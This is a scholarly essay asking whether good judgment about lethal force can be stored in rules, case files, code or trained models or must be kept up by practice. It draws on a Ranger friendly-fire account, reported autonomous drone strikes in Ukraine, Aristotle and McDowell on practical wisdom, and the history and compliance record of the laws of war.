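# Whether practical wisdom about lethal force can be stored in a specification or must be kept up by practice

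## What a lethal decision requires, and what it would mean to store the judgment behind it

Armed forces write down their standards for killing because most of the thousands of people involved in these decisions never meet the lawyers and commanders who set the standards. Treaties and orders set out what soldiers may attack, and training files preserve earlier decisions. More recently, armed forces have begun to build part of the choice into the weapon itself, using software and machine-learning models. Autonomous weapons have thus given practical importance to the old philosophical question of whether such records can hold good judgment about lethal force or whether that judgment lasts only among people who keep exercising it.

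### A decision in which every input agreed

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Ray Ramos (2026) describes a firefight in the Khowst mountains of Afghanistan in August 2009. His platoon of US Army Rangers was twenty hours into the fight and had climbed from seven thousand to ten thousand feet. Intercepted radio traffic indicated the enemy was tracking the patrol and closing in. Snipers reported seeing enemy movement through their scopes, and the machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorized them to fire. Their fire went to the wrong place and wounded two Rangers, one by gunshot and the other by a ricochet that nearly blinded the soldier.

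Nothing in that sequence looks careless, and it would have satisfied a rule that three sources must agree before anyone shoots. The sources may have been less independent than they seemed. The intercepts were evidence that an enemy was near, but not that the movement in a sniper's scope was that enemy. Once a platoon expects an enemy, it more easily takes each further report as confirmation.

The decision had several parts, and the failure was in identifying who or what was at the other end of the scope. Even when identification succeeds, intent can remain unclear, and it is harder to judge. Ramos gives the example of a child crouched by a roadside, who could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. A better lens would show that this is a child, but not what the child is doing, which soldiers work out from context, behavior and social cues.

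If the answer is a bomb, someone still has to weigh who else is close by, what harm the bomb would do to the next vehicle, and whether anything short of shooting would prevent it. They also have to consider waiting. Ramos could have withheld the authorization, at a real risk, since the enemy was reportedly closing on the patrol. Waiting is easy to leave out of a description of lethal judgment because it often ends in nothing happening. Unlike a shot, which produces a report, a soldier's decision not to shoot may leave no record, so the judgment behind it may be hard to recover from the files.

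Ramos concludes that a human must keep the lethal decision in close ground combat, but allows that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean. Ramos also allows that software combining the sensor feeds and flagging contradictions might have changed the outcome that day. The story alone supports less than that conclusion. An experienced leader with air support, radios and elite troops got it wrong, which is good evidence that such decisions are hard but doesn't show who or what would make them better.

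### The legal terms

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, regulates parts of this decision. Distinction requires attackers to target only combatants and military objectives, never civilians as such. Proportionality prohibits attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Precautions in attack are the steps an attacker must take to spare civilians, such as doing everything feasible to verify the target, choosing means that reduce the harm, and calling off the attack if the target turns out to be wrong. Rules of engagement are a force's own orders stating when, where and against whom its members may use weapons. They can be stricter than the law, and a commander can change them quickly.

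The principle of distinction protects civilians, and a soldier who hits his own side by mistake has not breached it, so it would not have stopped the shot in Khowst. A decision can be lawful and still badly judged, so even a perfect record of the law would leave out some of what a good platoon leader knows.

A Pentagon directive quoted by the Mitchell Institute (2024), an American aerospace research center, defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets after activation with no further action by an operator. The definition includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override. The directive also requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force," a phrase that is much debated. Deveraux (2026), in a monograph from the US Army War College Press, urges the department to stop fixating on what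 an operator can do after activation and to define appropriate judgment throughout the engagement process. That moves attention to the period before launch. If nobody can step in afterwards, whatever judgment governs the strike has to come from the people who planned it or from what the designers put into the machine.

### What autonomous weapons have reportedly done

By late 2026, such weapons had reportedly killed people in two attacks. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) writes in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that in the earlier attack, a swarm of ten drones killed at least two combatants near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, in 2024. The claim that AI identified the targets comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker with a commercial interest in the product.

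There is more evidence for the other attack. On July 6, 2026, Russian drones struck a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. The New York Times investigated, and Meduza, a Russian news outlet, summarized the findings in *NYT* (2026). The drones carried cameras but no antennas for contacting an operator, and none of the roughly six drones was transmitting radio signals. Investigators found small Nvidia computers inside, and the code on one of them indicated what kinds of target the drone had been trained to recognize. These findings rest on Ukrainian officials, experts and forensic investigators, who belong to one side of the war. Reporters photographed the computers in two wrecked drones, but the newspaper's article does not show the wreckage of the drone that caused the deaths.

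The investigators believe that an operator programs the drone to fly to a place such as a gas station, where the software selects the final target, such as a propane tank. Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that the drone failed to clear a building and exploded near sheltering civilians, and that its operators "selected a target category, not a victim." Ruberry (2026) reports in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* that experts believe these are the first deaths Russia has inflicted without a human in the loop.

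Activists say drones that can strike independently have been used in select instances but not widely, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). NPR's *Killer robots* (2026), published the same day in November, reports that humans are still in control for now, if very remotely. That may be true of most drone warfare, but it cannot be true of every strike if the August reporting is right. Both outlets were covering a UN conference in Geneva, which agreed to keep discussing a possible accord until 2028 but did not commit to binding rules.

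### Four forms of specification

Here, a specification is any record meant to produce decisions without its authors present. A printed card of orders in a soldier's pocket is one example. A drone under radio jamming is the extreme case because, as Castellanos-Jankiewicz points out, only inputs made before launch still matter.

Specifications take four forms. Rules state in words what to do or avoid, and a reader has to apply them. Cases describe past situations with the verdict and preferably the reasons, and the user looks for the closest match. Code replaces words with tests that a machine can run, such as checks on distance, time of day or coordinates. Trained weights are the numbers inside a machine-learning model. A training procedure adjusts them until the model's outputs fit a large set of examples, so nobody writes down the resulting rule, and it is difficult to extract afterwards.

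If the Ukrainian account is correct, the Zaporizhzhia drone followed a programmed course and used trained recognition to find targets. Its makers had stored what certain objects look like. No reported feature would have detected people sheltering beside those objects or made the drone hold off because of them. So far as anyone has reported, the drone stored only part of the identification that a lethal decision requires, and none of the other judgment.

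### Capture and durability

Anyone who relies on a specification needs to know whether it reproduces good judgment now (capture) and whether it stays correct when circumstances change (durability).

A list of hospitals that aircraft must not bomb can be complete on the day the staff compile it. It then has capture, because a pilot who follows it will spare every hospital, as a careful and well-informed officer would. But it lacks durability, because if a surgical team moves into a school three weeks later, the list no longer covers every hospital.

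The treaty wording on proportionality dates from 1977, in the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. No later weapon has made it obsolete, partly because it leaves the reader to decide how much harm is "excessive." A person with no judgment about war could not make that decision from the wording alone.

People on both sides of the dispute confuse capture with durability. A model's agreement with experienced officers on this year's footage is evidence of capture, but it doesn't show that the model will still agree with them next year. Nobody can conclude from an order's going badly out of date, which is a failure of durability, that a good order was impossible to write in the first place. Standards can also change while the facts stay the same. A command facing the same enemy on the same road may decide to accept less risk to civilians than it did last year, and every record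 of last year's decisions will then be out of date.

### A constructed example: digging beside a road at night

The following case is constructed. It is simple enough to run through each form of specification in turn.

Soldiers at a small base use a thermal camera to watch a stretch of road where insurgents have planted bombs. The camera shows bodies, but no faces and little detail. At 2 a.m. it shows one person digging at the edge of the road. The soldiers know that nobody in the district works the fields at that hour, and that the people who dug beside the road on earlier nights were laying bombs. They conclude that this person is probably doing the same. They also know that they have some time, because no vehicle is due before morning and a disposal team could inspect the spot at first light. Whether they fire or wait, they are relying on much more than the image.

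Suppose the unit wants its successors to decide as well as it does. It could write a rule that anyone digging within a few meters of the road between midnight and four counts as a suspected bomb-layer. It could keep a file of the earlier nights, recording what the watch saw, what it did and what the disposal team found. A programmer could turn the rule into thresholds for position, time and movement. Or engineers could train a model on the footage, using the soldiers' verdicts as labels. Any of these methods might work well for a season.

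Then the electricity supply changes, and the pumps have power only at night. Farmers start irrigating then, digging channels beside the road to lead the water to their fields. On the thermal camera, a farmer opening a channel at 2 a.m. looks the same as a man burying a bomb. The soldiers' values and the law have not changed, but the picture now means something different because of the new power schedule, which everyone in the village knows about but the camera does not show.

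Readers could easily conclude too much from this example. A specification could cope with the change if someone had thought to include the electricity timetable. A human watch that arrived last week and never speaks to the villagers might make the same mistake as the software.

### The two positions

Some critics object to autonomous weapons for reasons that don't depend on whether a record can capture judgment or preserve it. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross, told NPR that letting an algorithm determine life-and-death decisions crosses a moral red line, and that better technology cannot fix the problem. If Hinds is right, the objection holds even against a weapon whose judgment is flawless and stays so. The dispute over storing judgment is narrower and concerns only whether a record could capture such judgment and preserve it.

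On one view, the judgment behind a lethal decision could be stored, because it shows in decisions that people can describe, compare, test and write down. Deptula, in *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*, argues that responsibly designed weapons with suitable control measures can comply with the law of armed conflict and enhance the ethical use of force when their operators are experienced and know that law well. Heller (2023) adds that critics of these weapons measure them against an idealized soldier who perceives accurately and reasons rationally. Real soldiers get tired and frightened, and units lose knowledge when their members leave. Fatigue, fear and turnover don't affect a written record, every unit can have the same one, and a single correction reaches everyone who uses it. People who hold this view can grant that today's records are crude, but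 they see the gaps as engineering problems that more data, better sensors and regular revision will narrow.

On the opposing view, a record is a product of good judgment, useful only to people who already have some judgment of their own. This side draws on Aristotle's idea of practical wisdom, the trained ability to see what a particular situation calls for, and on the work of the philosophers Ludwig Wittgenstein and Alasdair MacIntyre and the sociologist Harry Collins. Its adherents think people acquire this ability by making decisions alongside others who are better at it and by answering for the results, as Ramos did when he told his commander at once that the decision and the responsibility were his. "AI computes; it does not judge," Ramos writes, and some of what is missing is not a data problem. *Crimes of Dispassion*, an essay on autonomous weapons and systematic killing, argues that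 there are limits to how far people should systematize their conduct, above all in collective violence. Adherents can accept that written law and standing orders are indispensable. But they expect such records to go wrong unnoticed once no community still makes the decisions, because the people making them are the ones who would have heard about the pumps.

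## Identifying what has to be preserved: practical wisdom and whether it can be written as rules

People who doubt that a record can hold good judgment take their account of that judgment largely from Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*, written around 350 BC. Aristotle names five states of mind through which people reach truth. He explains one of them, practical wisdom, mainly by contrasting it with scientific knowledge and craft.

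### Neither science nor craft

Aristotle held that scientific knowledge concerns things that cannot be otherwise. A proof about the angles of a triangle always holds, and a student can learn it from a page. Nobody can prove in this way that a soldier should fire on a particular person, because the answer depends on facts that could have been different and may change.

Craft does deal with changeable things, but it aims at a product. An inspector can judge a house without knowing what the builder was like. Action has no separate product, since acting well is itself the aim. Aristotle also uses deliberate mistakes to tell the two apart. A mason who lays a crooked wall on purpose is a better mason than one who cannot lay a straight one. With practical wisdom, the deliberate mistake is worse, so someone who knowingly kills the wrong person has failed worse than someone who does it by accident.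 Much of soldiering is craft by this test, including marksmanship and tuning a thermal camera. The disputed part is deciding whether to use force once the picture is sharp and the weapon accurate.

Aristotle defines practical wisdom as a "true and reasoned state of capacity to act" on what is good or bad for human beings. It includes general knowledge, but knowledge of particulars matters more. Someone who knows that light meats are wholesome, but not which meats are light, will do less for a patient's health than someone who knows only that chicken is wholesome. Similarly, an officer who can recite the law of distinction but cannot tell a farmer from a bomb-layer will protect few civilians. Learning particulars takes experience, and experience takes time, which Aristotle thinks is why young people can be mathematicians but not practically wise. He compares the ability to perception, and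 advises listening to experienced people even when they cannot prove what they say, "because experience has given them an eye."

That advice partly supports both sides. Sayings can be written down, so a file of good officers' verdicts would be worth consulting even where the officers gave no reasons. But a living adviser can also answer questions about new cases.

Practical wisdom depends on character too. Aristotle uses "cleverness" for the ability to reach whatever goal one has set, and a bad person can have plenty of it. Pleasure and pain distort beliefs about what to do, though not beliefs about triangles. Soldiers who have lost friends to roadside bombs may still estimate distances correctly but come to regard everyone they see digging as an enemy. Aristotle concludes that nobody can be practically wise without being good.

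In the same book, Aristotle says people can forget a purely reasoned state of mind but cannot forget practical wisdom. This is awkward for those who use him to argue that judgment needs constant exercise. Modern writers such as Shannon Vallor think moral skill does fade with disuse. Even if Aristotle is right about individuals, an armed force still loses its experienced people to retirement and death.

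### Equity and the lead ruler

An earlier chapter of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, *Of equity*, deals with written rules. Aristotle argues that every law is general, and that on some matters no general statement can be correct. The lawgiver therefore writes down what holds in most cases, knowing that it will not hold in all. The defect lies in the nature of human action, not in the law or the lawgiver. When an exception arises, it is right to correct the law as the lawgiver would have if present. Aristotle calls this correction equity.

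The road example from the previous section shows what equity involves. A rule that treated anyone digging there between midnight and four as a suspected bomb-layer was right for a season. Its author would have made an exception for farmers if told about the new electricity schedule. But a specification has to work without its author, so someone else must notice that an exception is needed and make it.

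Aristotle compares equity to the lead ruler used by masons on Lesbos, which bent to fit each stone. He likens the ruler to a decree issued for one occasion, as opposed to a standing law. Rules of engagement, which a commander can change quickly, are closer to decrees than the Geneva Conventions are.

The image has a drawback, since a ruler that bends to every stone cannot show a mason that a stone is crooked. Similarly, a commander who badly wants to strike could call an exception to the rules equity. Aristotle's description of the equitable person offers some protection against this, because such a person takes less than their due even with the law on their side. Applied to lethal force, that means holding fire when the rules would permit a shot, and it does not justify shooting when they forbid it.

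The chapter proves less than some of its admirers think. Aristotle says the lawgiver would have written the exception into the law if he had thought of the case, so people can add each exception to the rules once they have thought of it. But nobody can list every exception in advance. Someone who thinks judgment can be stored in a specification can accept all this and reply that the list needs regular revision.

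### McDowell's argument that no code is complete

The philosopher John McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, argues for a stronger claim, starting from the example of kindness. A kind person reliably acts kindly when the situation calls for it. A lioness also reliably defends her cubs, but she does so by instinct. The kind person acts because the situation calls for kindness, and so must notice each time that it does. McDowell calls this ability a "reliable sensitivity" to what situations require. He likens it to perception and counts what it detects as knowledge.

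Kindness requires being able to tell when sparing one person's feelings would be wrong because another person has a right that matters more. Someone without this ability will be gentle at the wrong moments, and McDowell would not call that kindness. The same holds for the other virtues, so the virtues amount to a single complex ability to see what a situation requires. An engineer who stored concern for civilians in one module and concern for the platoon in another would still need a way to decide which should prevail in a given situation.

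McDowell also denies that this ability consists in weighing reasons for and against. When courage is called for, a courageous person no longer counts the danger as a reason to leave. The danger is "silenced," in McDowell's word, rather than outweighed by duty. A person who is tempted to seek safety but resists has self-control, which Aristotle ranks below virtue.

McDowell thinks that even if virtue is knowledge, a whole moral outlook cannot be written as a set of principles from which, together with the facts, a person could deduce what to do. One such principle might be to fire on anyone laying a bomb when no lesser measure would prevent the harm. If this person is laying a bomb and no lesser measure would do, the order to fire follows. But however subtle the drafter, cases would turn up where "a mechanical application of the rules would strike one as wrong."

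McDowell argues that acting consistently need not mean following a principle someone could state. Many readers resist his view because they assume it must, an assumption he calls a prejudice. Drawing on Wittgenstein, he replies that even continuing a number series relies on a shared sense of what counts as going on in the same way. He also uses the example of a teacher who shows a pupil what to do in a few instances and talks about why, without ever stating a complete principle. The pupil then copes with new instances. Supposing that the pupil has secretly worked out a universal formula makes this harder to explain, because the pupil would have had to guess the formula from the same few examples. McDowell thinks the instruction sharpens the pupil's sense of which situations are alike, against a background of common human nature and shared ways of life.

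When several concerns bear on a situation, a person with good judgment sees which fact matters most. In McDowell's example, someone misses a pleasant party to comfort a friend in trouble. They know that the party would be fun and that the friend needs comfort, but the second fact stands out to them. McDowell denies that anyone could rank concerns in advance for every predicament, though such a ranking would explain this choice. The soldiers watching the road know that people who dug there before were laying bombs, and that no vehicle is due before morning. A clerk could record both facts, but on McDowell's account the judgment lies in seeing that the empty road matters most tonight, because it gives the soldiers time to wait.

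McDowell's argument depends on the claim that practical wisdom cannot be codified, but he does not prove it. He says that codification should seem quite implausible "to an unprejudiced eye", cites Aristotle in support, and spends most of his effort rebutting a reason to expect a code. This leaves open the possibility that a good enough drafter could write one.

McDowell's claim is also about whether rules can capture practical wisdom at all, which is a separate question from whether an adequate code would stay adequate. He says the rules would go wrong "not necessarily because one had changed one's mind." In a note he explicitly distinguishes this failure from a change of mind, though he concedes that the line between them is not sharp. People cannot always tell whether they have discovered what their outlook required all along or have revised it. If McDowell is right, a written code is inadequate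 from the start, even if the war and everyone's values never change afterward.

### From virtue to autonomous weapons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, turn the claim against autonomous weapons. They wanted an objection that better engineering could not remove. John Danaher, in the blog post *Should we stop killer robots* (2015), reconstructs the first of their two arguments like this:

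1. Autonomous weapons can exercise moral judgment only if moral judgment is codifiable.
2. Moral judgment is not codifiable.
3. So autonomous weapons cannot exercise moral judgment.

The argument supports a conclusion about using the weapons only if we also assume that whoever decides to kill in war must be capable of moral judgment. This assumption comes from just war theory, the philosophical tradition on when and how people may fight.

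Purves and colleagues focus mainly on the second premise. They cite McDowell, but also philosophers who believe in moral principles and think that applying them takes judgment. They take no position on whether judgment consists of consciousness, practical wisdom or something else. They rely on the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus for the claim that a computer could not reproduce judgment. Dreyfus argued that lists of instructions cannot replicate the tacit knowledge behind human decisions.

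They accept that machines might get the facts wrong less often than soldiers and carry out sound decisions more reliably, for example by reacting in time, but they expect machines to go on making moral mistakes. Danaher tests this position with invented figures that make it hard to insist on using a soldier: the soldier has sound moral judgment but picks the wrong target 20 percent of the time, while a machine with no moral judgment does so 5 percent of the time.

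Their second argument doesn't depend on whether moral judgment can be written as rules. According to *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, a short reply in the journal *Res Publica*, Purves and colleagues hold that deploying these weapons would be wrong even if their moral decisions were as good as a human's, because the weapons could not act for the right reasons. They compare such a weapon to a sociopathic soldier who is unmoved by moral considerations. Armies enlist a few such people by accident, but a government that fielded them in large numbers as a matter of policy would be doing something worse.

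Purves and colleagues hold that there is always a strong reason against letting autonomous weapons make life-or-death decisions, but that other reasons can outweigh it, so they do not call for an absolute ban. It might be outweighed, for instance, if the weapons made far fewer mistakes than soldiers. They apply this view to an imagined landmine that can tell soldiers from civilians. Unlike an ordinary mine, it would choose whom to kill, and it would do so without the right reasons. They still concede that sparing civilians would be a moral improvement.

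Some military ethicists reject the assumption that the weapon itself must judge. Filler, in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, observes that nobody has ever required a rifle or a cruise missile to have intentions, because the intentions belong to the people who authorize its use. If so, the first argument no longer counts directly against the weapon. But a commander who authorizes it still needs to know whether it will pick the targets a good officer would have picked.

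### What defenders of principles concede

McDowell's claim belongs to a wider dispute over moral principles. Particularists think moral judgment can do without them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* says that, on this view, principles are "at best crutches that a morally sensitive person would not require." Generalists think moral judgment depends on principles. If they are right, it might seem that a written specification could hold practical wisdom after all.

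Hooker (1999), in *Moral Particularism*, defends a generalism that goes back to W. D. Ross, which holds that some features of an act always count for it and others always count against it. This would help less than one might expect in writing practical wisdom as rules, because a feature that always counts against an act can still be outweighed. Stealing someone's change to call an ambulance can be right because the emergency outweighs the theft, though the theft still counts against the act. In an example that applies directly to lethal force, Hooker argues that killing a self-aware person against their will always counts against an act if that person poses no physical threat to anyone else.

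A force would be right to write that down. But generalists who follow Ross deny that such considerations come in a fixed order of priority. Hooker sketches such an order: never do A, never do B unless it is necessary to avoid A, and so on. It would settle every conflict between duties without calling for judgment. Ross's followers hold that people need judgment to resolve some conflicts, and often to decide whether a principle applies at all. Morality would be codifiable, in the sense that matters for storage, if someone without moral judgment could apply its rules. Hooker and McDowell agree that it isn't codifiable in that sense.

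Hooker also wants principles because people find it hard to form stable expectations when questions of justice and rights are not settled in concrete terms. A review of Jonathan Dancy's particularist book *Ethics without Principles* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews likewise stresses public trust and reliable mutual expectations. In war this is a strong reason to write rules down, even rules that fall short of the best judgment. Villagers who know that soldiers will not fire on anyone inside a marked clinic can act on that knowledge, which they could not do if the decision were left to a lieutenant's judgment, however good.

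*Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), an entry in the same encyclopedia by the philosophers Michael Ridge and Sean McKeever, gives storage more support because its argument starts from practical wisdom itself. They argue that a wise person could reliably reach the right answer across the full range of new situations only if those situations had a pattern, with a finite number of considerations that can matter and a finite number of conditions that change how they matter. A rifle on a man's shoulder might suggest hostility in one valley and nothing in the next, where herders carry rifles against wolves. A rule could state when such reversals happen, although particularists cite them as evidence against rules. Practical wisdom could also have rules even if wise people simply see what to do, just as grammar can have rules even though a fluent speaker simply sees that a sentence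 is ungrammatical.

Critics answer that this assumes too much about how far practical wisdom reaches. It may be a broad skill that fails in utterly novel circumstances, in which case explaining it doesn't require a complete set of principles. But this answer also weakens the case for expecting a living community's judgment to outlast its records. Experienced officers may also go wrong when a war changes enough, so their advantage over an old rulebook becomes a matter of degree.

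Ridge and McKeever's conclusion is also limited, because a pattern can exist, and a wise person can grasp it implicitly, without anyone being able to write it out. *Principled Ethics* (2006) defends "generalism as a regulative ideal," which treats a full set of principles as something to work toward. A force that keeps revising its rules after each mistake is already working toward one, but the ideal sets no date by which the force can safely stop revising them.

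### Why "no list of rules" does not mean "no machine"

The first premise of the argument against autonomous weapons is that a machine can exercise moral judgment only if someone can codify it. Danaher objects that a machine learning model can learn from sample cases without anyone writing down moral principles. A copy of a human brain running on a computer, which Danaher also mentions, would not need written principles either, though nobody knows whether such a copy is possible.

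Widening the meaning of "codifiable" could save the first premise. A trained model is a finite set of numbers that a computer can run without any moral judgment, so in this wide sense a model that decided well would be a code. But the second premise would then have to be that no finite procedure of any kind could match good judgment. McDowell argues only that good judgment cannot be captured in a verbal formula from which a person could deduce what to do. He allows that a physiological mechanism might give scientists good grounds for predicting how someone will go on. So the argument needs a wide sense of "codifiable" to make its first premise true and a narrow one to make its second plausible.

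Particularists and generalists usually both accept supervenience, the principle that two situations cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some other way. If two nights beside the road are alike in every respect, the right decision is the same on both. It follows that a complete mapping from facts to right decisions exists, even if nobody can state it. Ridge and McKeever report that both sides agree such a mapping is not a moral principle. It would be a gigantic list of alternatives, cluttered with irrelevant detail, and it would explain nothing. But to choose correctly, a machine would only have to approximate the mapping well enough in the situations where people use it, which it could do without explaining anything.

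None of this shows that training can find a good approximation. The right decision may also depend on facts that never reach the machine, such as the electricity timetable. McDowell's account of learning still supports a more modest worry. On his account, pupils extend a few examples correctly because they share a nature and a way of life with their teachers. A model shares little of that, so it may match its teachers' answers on every example and then differ from them on new cases. We have to find out by experiment how often this happens, because arguments about codes cannot settle it.

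### Right answers and good agents

Aristotle raises a question close to that of storage when he asks why anyone should acquire practical wisdom if they could obey someone who has it, just as people who want to be healthy follow medical advice without studying medicine. Part of his answer is that a person can do everything a just person would do and still not be just, for example by acting unwillingly or in ignorance. A just person chooses just acts for their own sake. This answer concerns the character of the person who obeys, and Aristotle does not say that this person would act wrongly. An armed force whose aim is to prevent wrongful deaths could therefore accept his answer and still rely on orders printed on cards.

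Several of the arguments against autonomous weapons are also about the agent. The second argument of Purves and colleagues concerns only the agent, because it grants that the machine decides as well as a person. Their first argument, that a weapon cannot exercise moral judgment, could mean either that it will choose the wrong targets or that its choices, however good, do not count as judgment. Only wrong choices would show that something was lost when practical wisdom was stored in a specification. McDowell's point about silenced reasons allows a similar distinction between the agent and the action. Two soldiers may both hold a position but differ in virtue, if one never thinks of running and the other masters the urge to run.

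Filler writes that machines "do not seek revenge, but neither can they recognize mercy." If a machine fires where a merciful soldier would have held back, it has made the wrong decision, and the record it relies on is incomplete. If it holds back in every such case but feels nothing, the remaining objection is that a machine should not be making the decision. That may be a good reason to forbid the weapon, but it is not evidence that the judgment was lost.

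Good character still matters to whether practical wisdom can be stored, because Aristotle thinks vice also makes people see situations wrongly. Grief and fear don't mislead a machine, but they can mislead the people who supply its examples. A model trained on the verdicts of an embittered unit could reproduce and apply that unit's idea of who the enemy is without feeling its bitterness. Whoever builds the record therefore has to consider whose judgment goes into it.

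The reasons behind a decision matter too, even for someone who cares only about results. Aristotle notes that people sometimes reach the right conclusion through a false step in their reasoning, and he does not count that as good deliberation. The soldiers at the road could have recorded that people who dig there at night are laying bombs. For a season their judgments would have been correct, because nobody in the district had any other reason to be there at that hour. But if the record left out that reason, its users would have had no cause to reconsider when the pumps began running at night.

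## Writing restraint into law

Written law is the oldest kind of specification for lethal force, and it offers the best evidence that restraint can be stored in one. McDowell and Hooker agree that nobody could write down all of good judgment as rules for people who have none, but an army may not need all of it. A soldier without good judgment can still follow an order not to shoot prisoners, and an army that obeys that order prevents some of the worst killings in war. Enemy governments can also sign the same treaty, even though their armies have no common practice through which one could teach the other when to hold fire.

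### From custom to treaty

For most of history, armies that restrained themselves did so by custom. Soldiers expected the other side to respect a white flag and to spare men who surrendered, and many thought poison dishonorable. Enemies occasionally agreed to written terms for a single war, as Simón Bolívar and the Spanish commander Pablo Morillo did in 1820.

In April 1863, during the American Civil War, the Union army issued the first influential modern code of war, 157 articles drafted by Francis Lieber, a professor at Columbia College in New York. Much of the Lieber Code records what Lieber took to be existing usage, and it also includes exceptions. Refusing to take prisoners, or giving "no quarter," was against the usage of modern war, but a commander "in great straits" could order it if taking prisoners would endanger his own force's survival. Soldiers had to spare unarmed citizens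 as far as the demands of war allowed.

Lieber's code applied only to Union troops. The first Geneva Convention, in 1864, committed several governments to protecting wounded soldiers and the people treating them. The Hague conferences of 1899 and 1907 produced general regulations for war on land. These forbid killing an enemy who has surrendered or declaring that no quarter will be given, and they don't include Lieber's exception for commanders in trouble.

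The four Geneva Conventions of 1949 protect the wounded on land, the wounded and shipwrecked at sea, prisoners of war, and civilians in enemy hands. They also set minimum protections for civil wars for the first time. They contain little about bombing, although it had destroyed dozens of cities in the Second World War. Additional Protocol I addressed bombing in 1977. It turned the old custom of distinction into detailed treaty law and was the first treaty to set out the rules on proportionality and precautions in attack in full. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it, so American forces follow only the rules in it that their government accepts as custom.

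### Bright lines and standards

The treaties contain two kinds of rule, bright lines and standards. A bright line depends on a fact that someone can check without weighing anything. A standard specifies a consideration, but the person applying it must decide what is excessive.

| Rule | Kind | What someone still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Do not kill an enemy who has surrendered (Hague Regulations, 1899 and 1907) | Bright line | Whether he has surrendered |
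| Do not use bullets that expand or flatten easily in the body (Hague Declaration, 1899) | Bright line | Nothing, once the army has chosen its ammunition |
| Do not use lasers designed to blind people permanently (Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons, 1995) | Bright line | Nothing, once the army has chosen its equipment |
| Do not attack if the expected civilian harm would be "excessive" (Additional Protocol I, 1977) | Standard | How much harm a given military advantage can justify |
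| Do everything "feasible" to verify the target (Additional Protocol I, 1977) | Standard | How much time and risk to spend on checking |

Bright-line rules come close to being something a specification can store, because people without moral judgment can apply them. If a weapon such as poison gas is banned, officials can make the decision once, when they buy equipment, and soldiers who never receive the weapon cannot misuse it.

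But a bright-line rule can fail to cover conduct it was meant to prevent. Morrow (2009), in *The Laws of War as an International Institution*, describes how Germany got around the 1899 ban on gas. The ban covered projectiles that spread gas, so at Ypres in 1915 German troops released it from cylinders, and Germany claimed to have kept to the treaty. Britain and France responded with cylinders of their own, and in February 1916 France began firing gas shells, which the treaty explicitly banned. Under Aristotle's principle of equity, the ban would already have covered cylinders, because the drafters would surely have included them if they had thought of them. But Germany had no wish to read the rule that way. In 1925 the Geneva Protocol extended the ban to poisonous gases in general and to "all analogous liquids, materials or devices."

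The rule on surrender has a different weakness. Morrow notes that Japanese soldiers in the Second World War sometimes showed a white flag to lure Americans into the open. In response, American troops ignored white flags and stopped taking Japanese prisoners. The rule still depended on whether a man had surrendered, but soldiers no longer trusted the usual sign of it.

Standards are harder than rules to evade by a trick of wording, but they leave more to judgment. The US Law of War Manual, the Pentagon's legal guide for its own forces, defines feasible precautions as those "practicable or practically possible" in all the circumstances, humanitarian and military. An officer who did not already know how much checking was reasonable would learn little from this definition. But its vagueness helps the wording last, as it does with "excessive."

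Bright-line rules that name a technology can go out of date along with it, as the ban on gas projectiles did. Rules that describe a person's condition have lasted better. The core of the rule against killing people who have surrendered has stood since 1899, and it settles real cases. Within that narrow range, written law has captured practical wisdom about lethal force in a durable form.

### The Martens clause

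The people who wrote the treaties did not think the text was complete. In 1899 the delegates at The Hague could not agree on whether inhabitants who take up arms against an occupying army count as lawful fighters. Fyodor Martens, a Russian jurist and delegate, proposed a declaration that let the conference go ahead without settling the matter, and the delegates put it in the preamble. The declaration keeps people in cases that the regulations omit under the protection of principles derived from established usage, "the laws of humanity" and the "public conscience" until governments issue a more complete code.

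Article 1 of Additional Protocol I (1977) contains a version of the clause. The drafters dropped the words about a more complete code, so the clause no longer implies that the gaps are temporary.

Lawyers disagree about the legal effect of the Martens clause. Some think it can create obligations by itself. Others read it as a reminder that custom still applies, and that a weapon is not permitted just because a treaty doesn't mention it. Even this modest reading weakens the sort of argument Germany made about cylinders. On either reading, people must look beyond the text to usage and conscience, which last only as long as people keep them up. This strongly supports the view that judgment depends on practice, though opponents of that view can reply that the clause is itself a written rule and has lasted since 1899.

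### Whether written law restrains armies

A rule can be right and still be ignored. Iran and Iraq were both parties to the 1925 ban on chemical weapons when Iraq attacked Iranian troops with mustard gas in the 1980s and publicly denied it. Studies of compliance measure whether written rules change what armies do, which is a separate question from capture or durability. Anyone relying on text also needs to know the answer to it.

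The most discouraging result is in *Covenants Without the Sword* (Valentino, Huth and Croco 2006), which analyzed all wars between states from 1900 to 2003 and found no evidence that signatories of the Hague or Geneva Conventions intentionally killed fewer civilians than other states did. This held for democracies, for wars in which both sides had joined the treaty, and with the world wars excluded. The killing varied with strategy and circumstances, and was higher in wars of attrition, in campaigns against guerrillas, in long wars and when states had expansive aims. The paper concludes that states target civilians when they expect this to force an early surrender or to damage the enemy's war production.

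Morrow studied more of the law. His data cover wars between states from the Boxer Rebellion, which began in 1899, to the Gulf War of 1991. Each case records how one state treated one enemy in one of nine areas, such as prisoners, chemical weapons or conduct at sea. Using mainly the work of historians, his team scored how serious the violations were and how frequent, and combined the scores into four levels. They had evidence for 947 cases:

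| Level | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | 385 | 41% |
| High compliance (minor, or infrequent major, violations) | 306 | 32% |
| Low compliance (frequent major violations) | 195 | 21% |
| Noncompliance (the state ignored the rules) | 61 | 6% |

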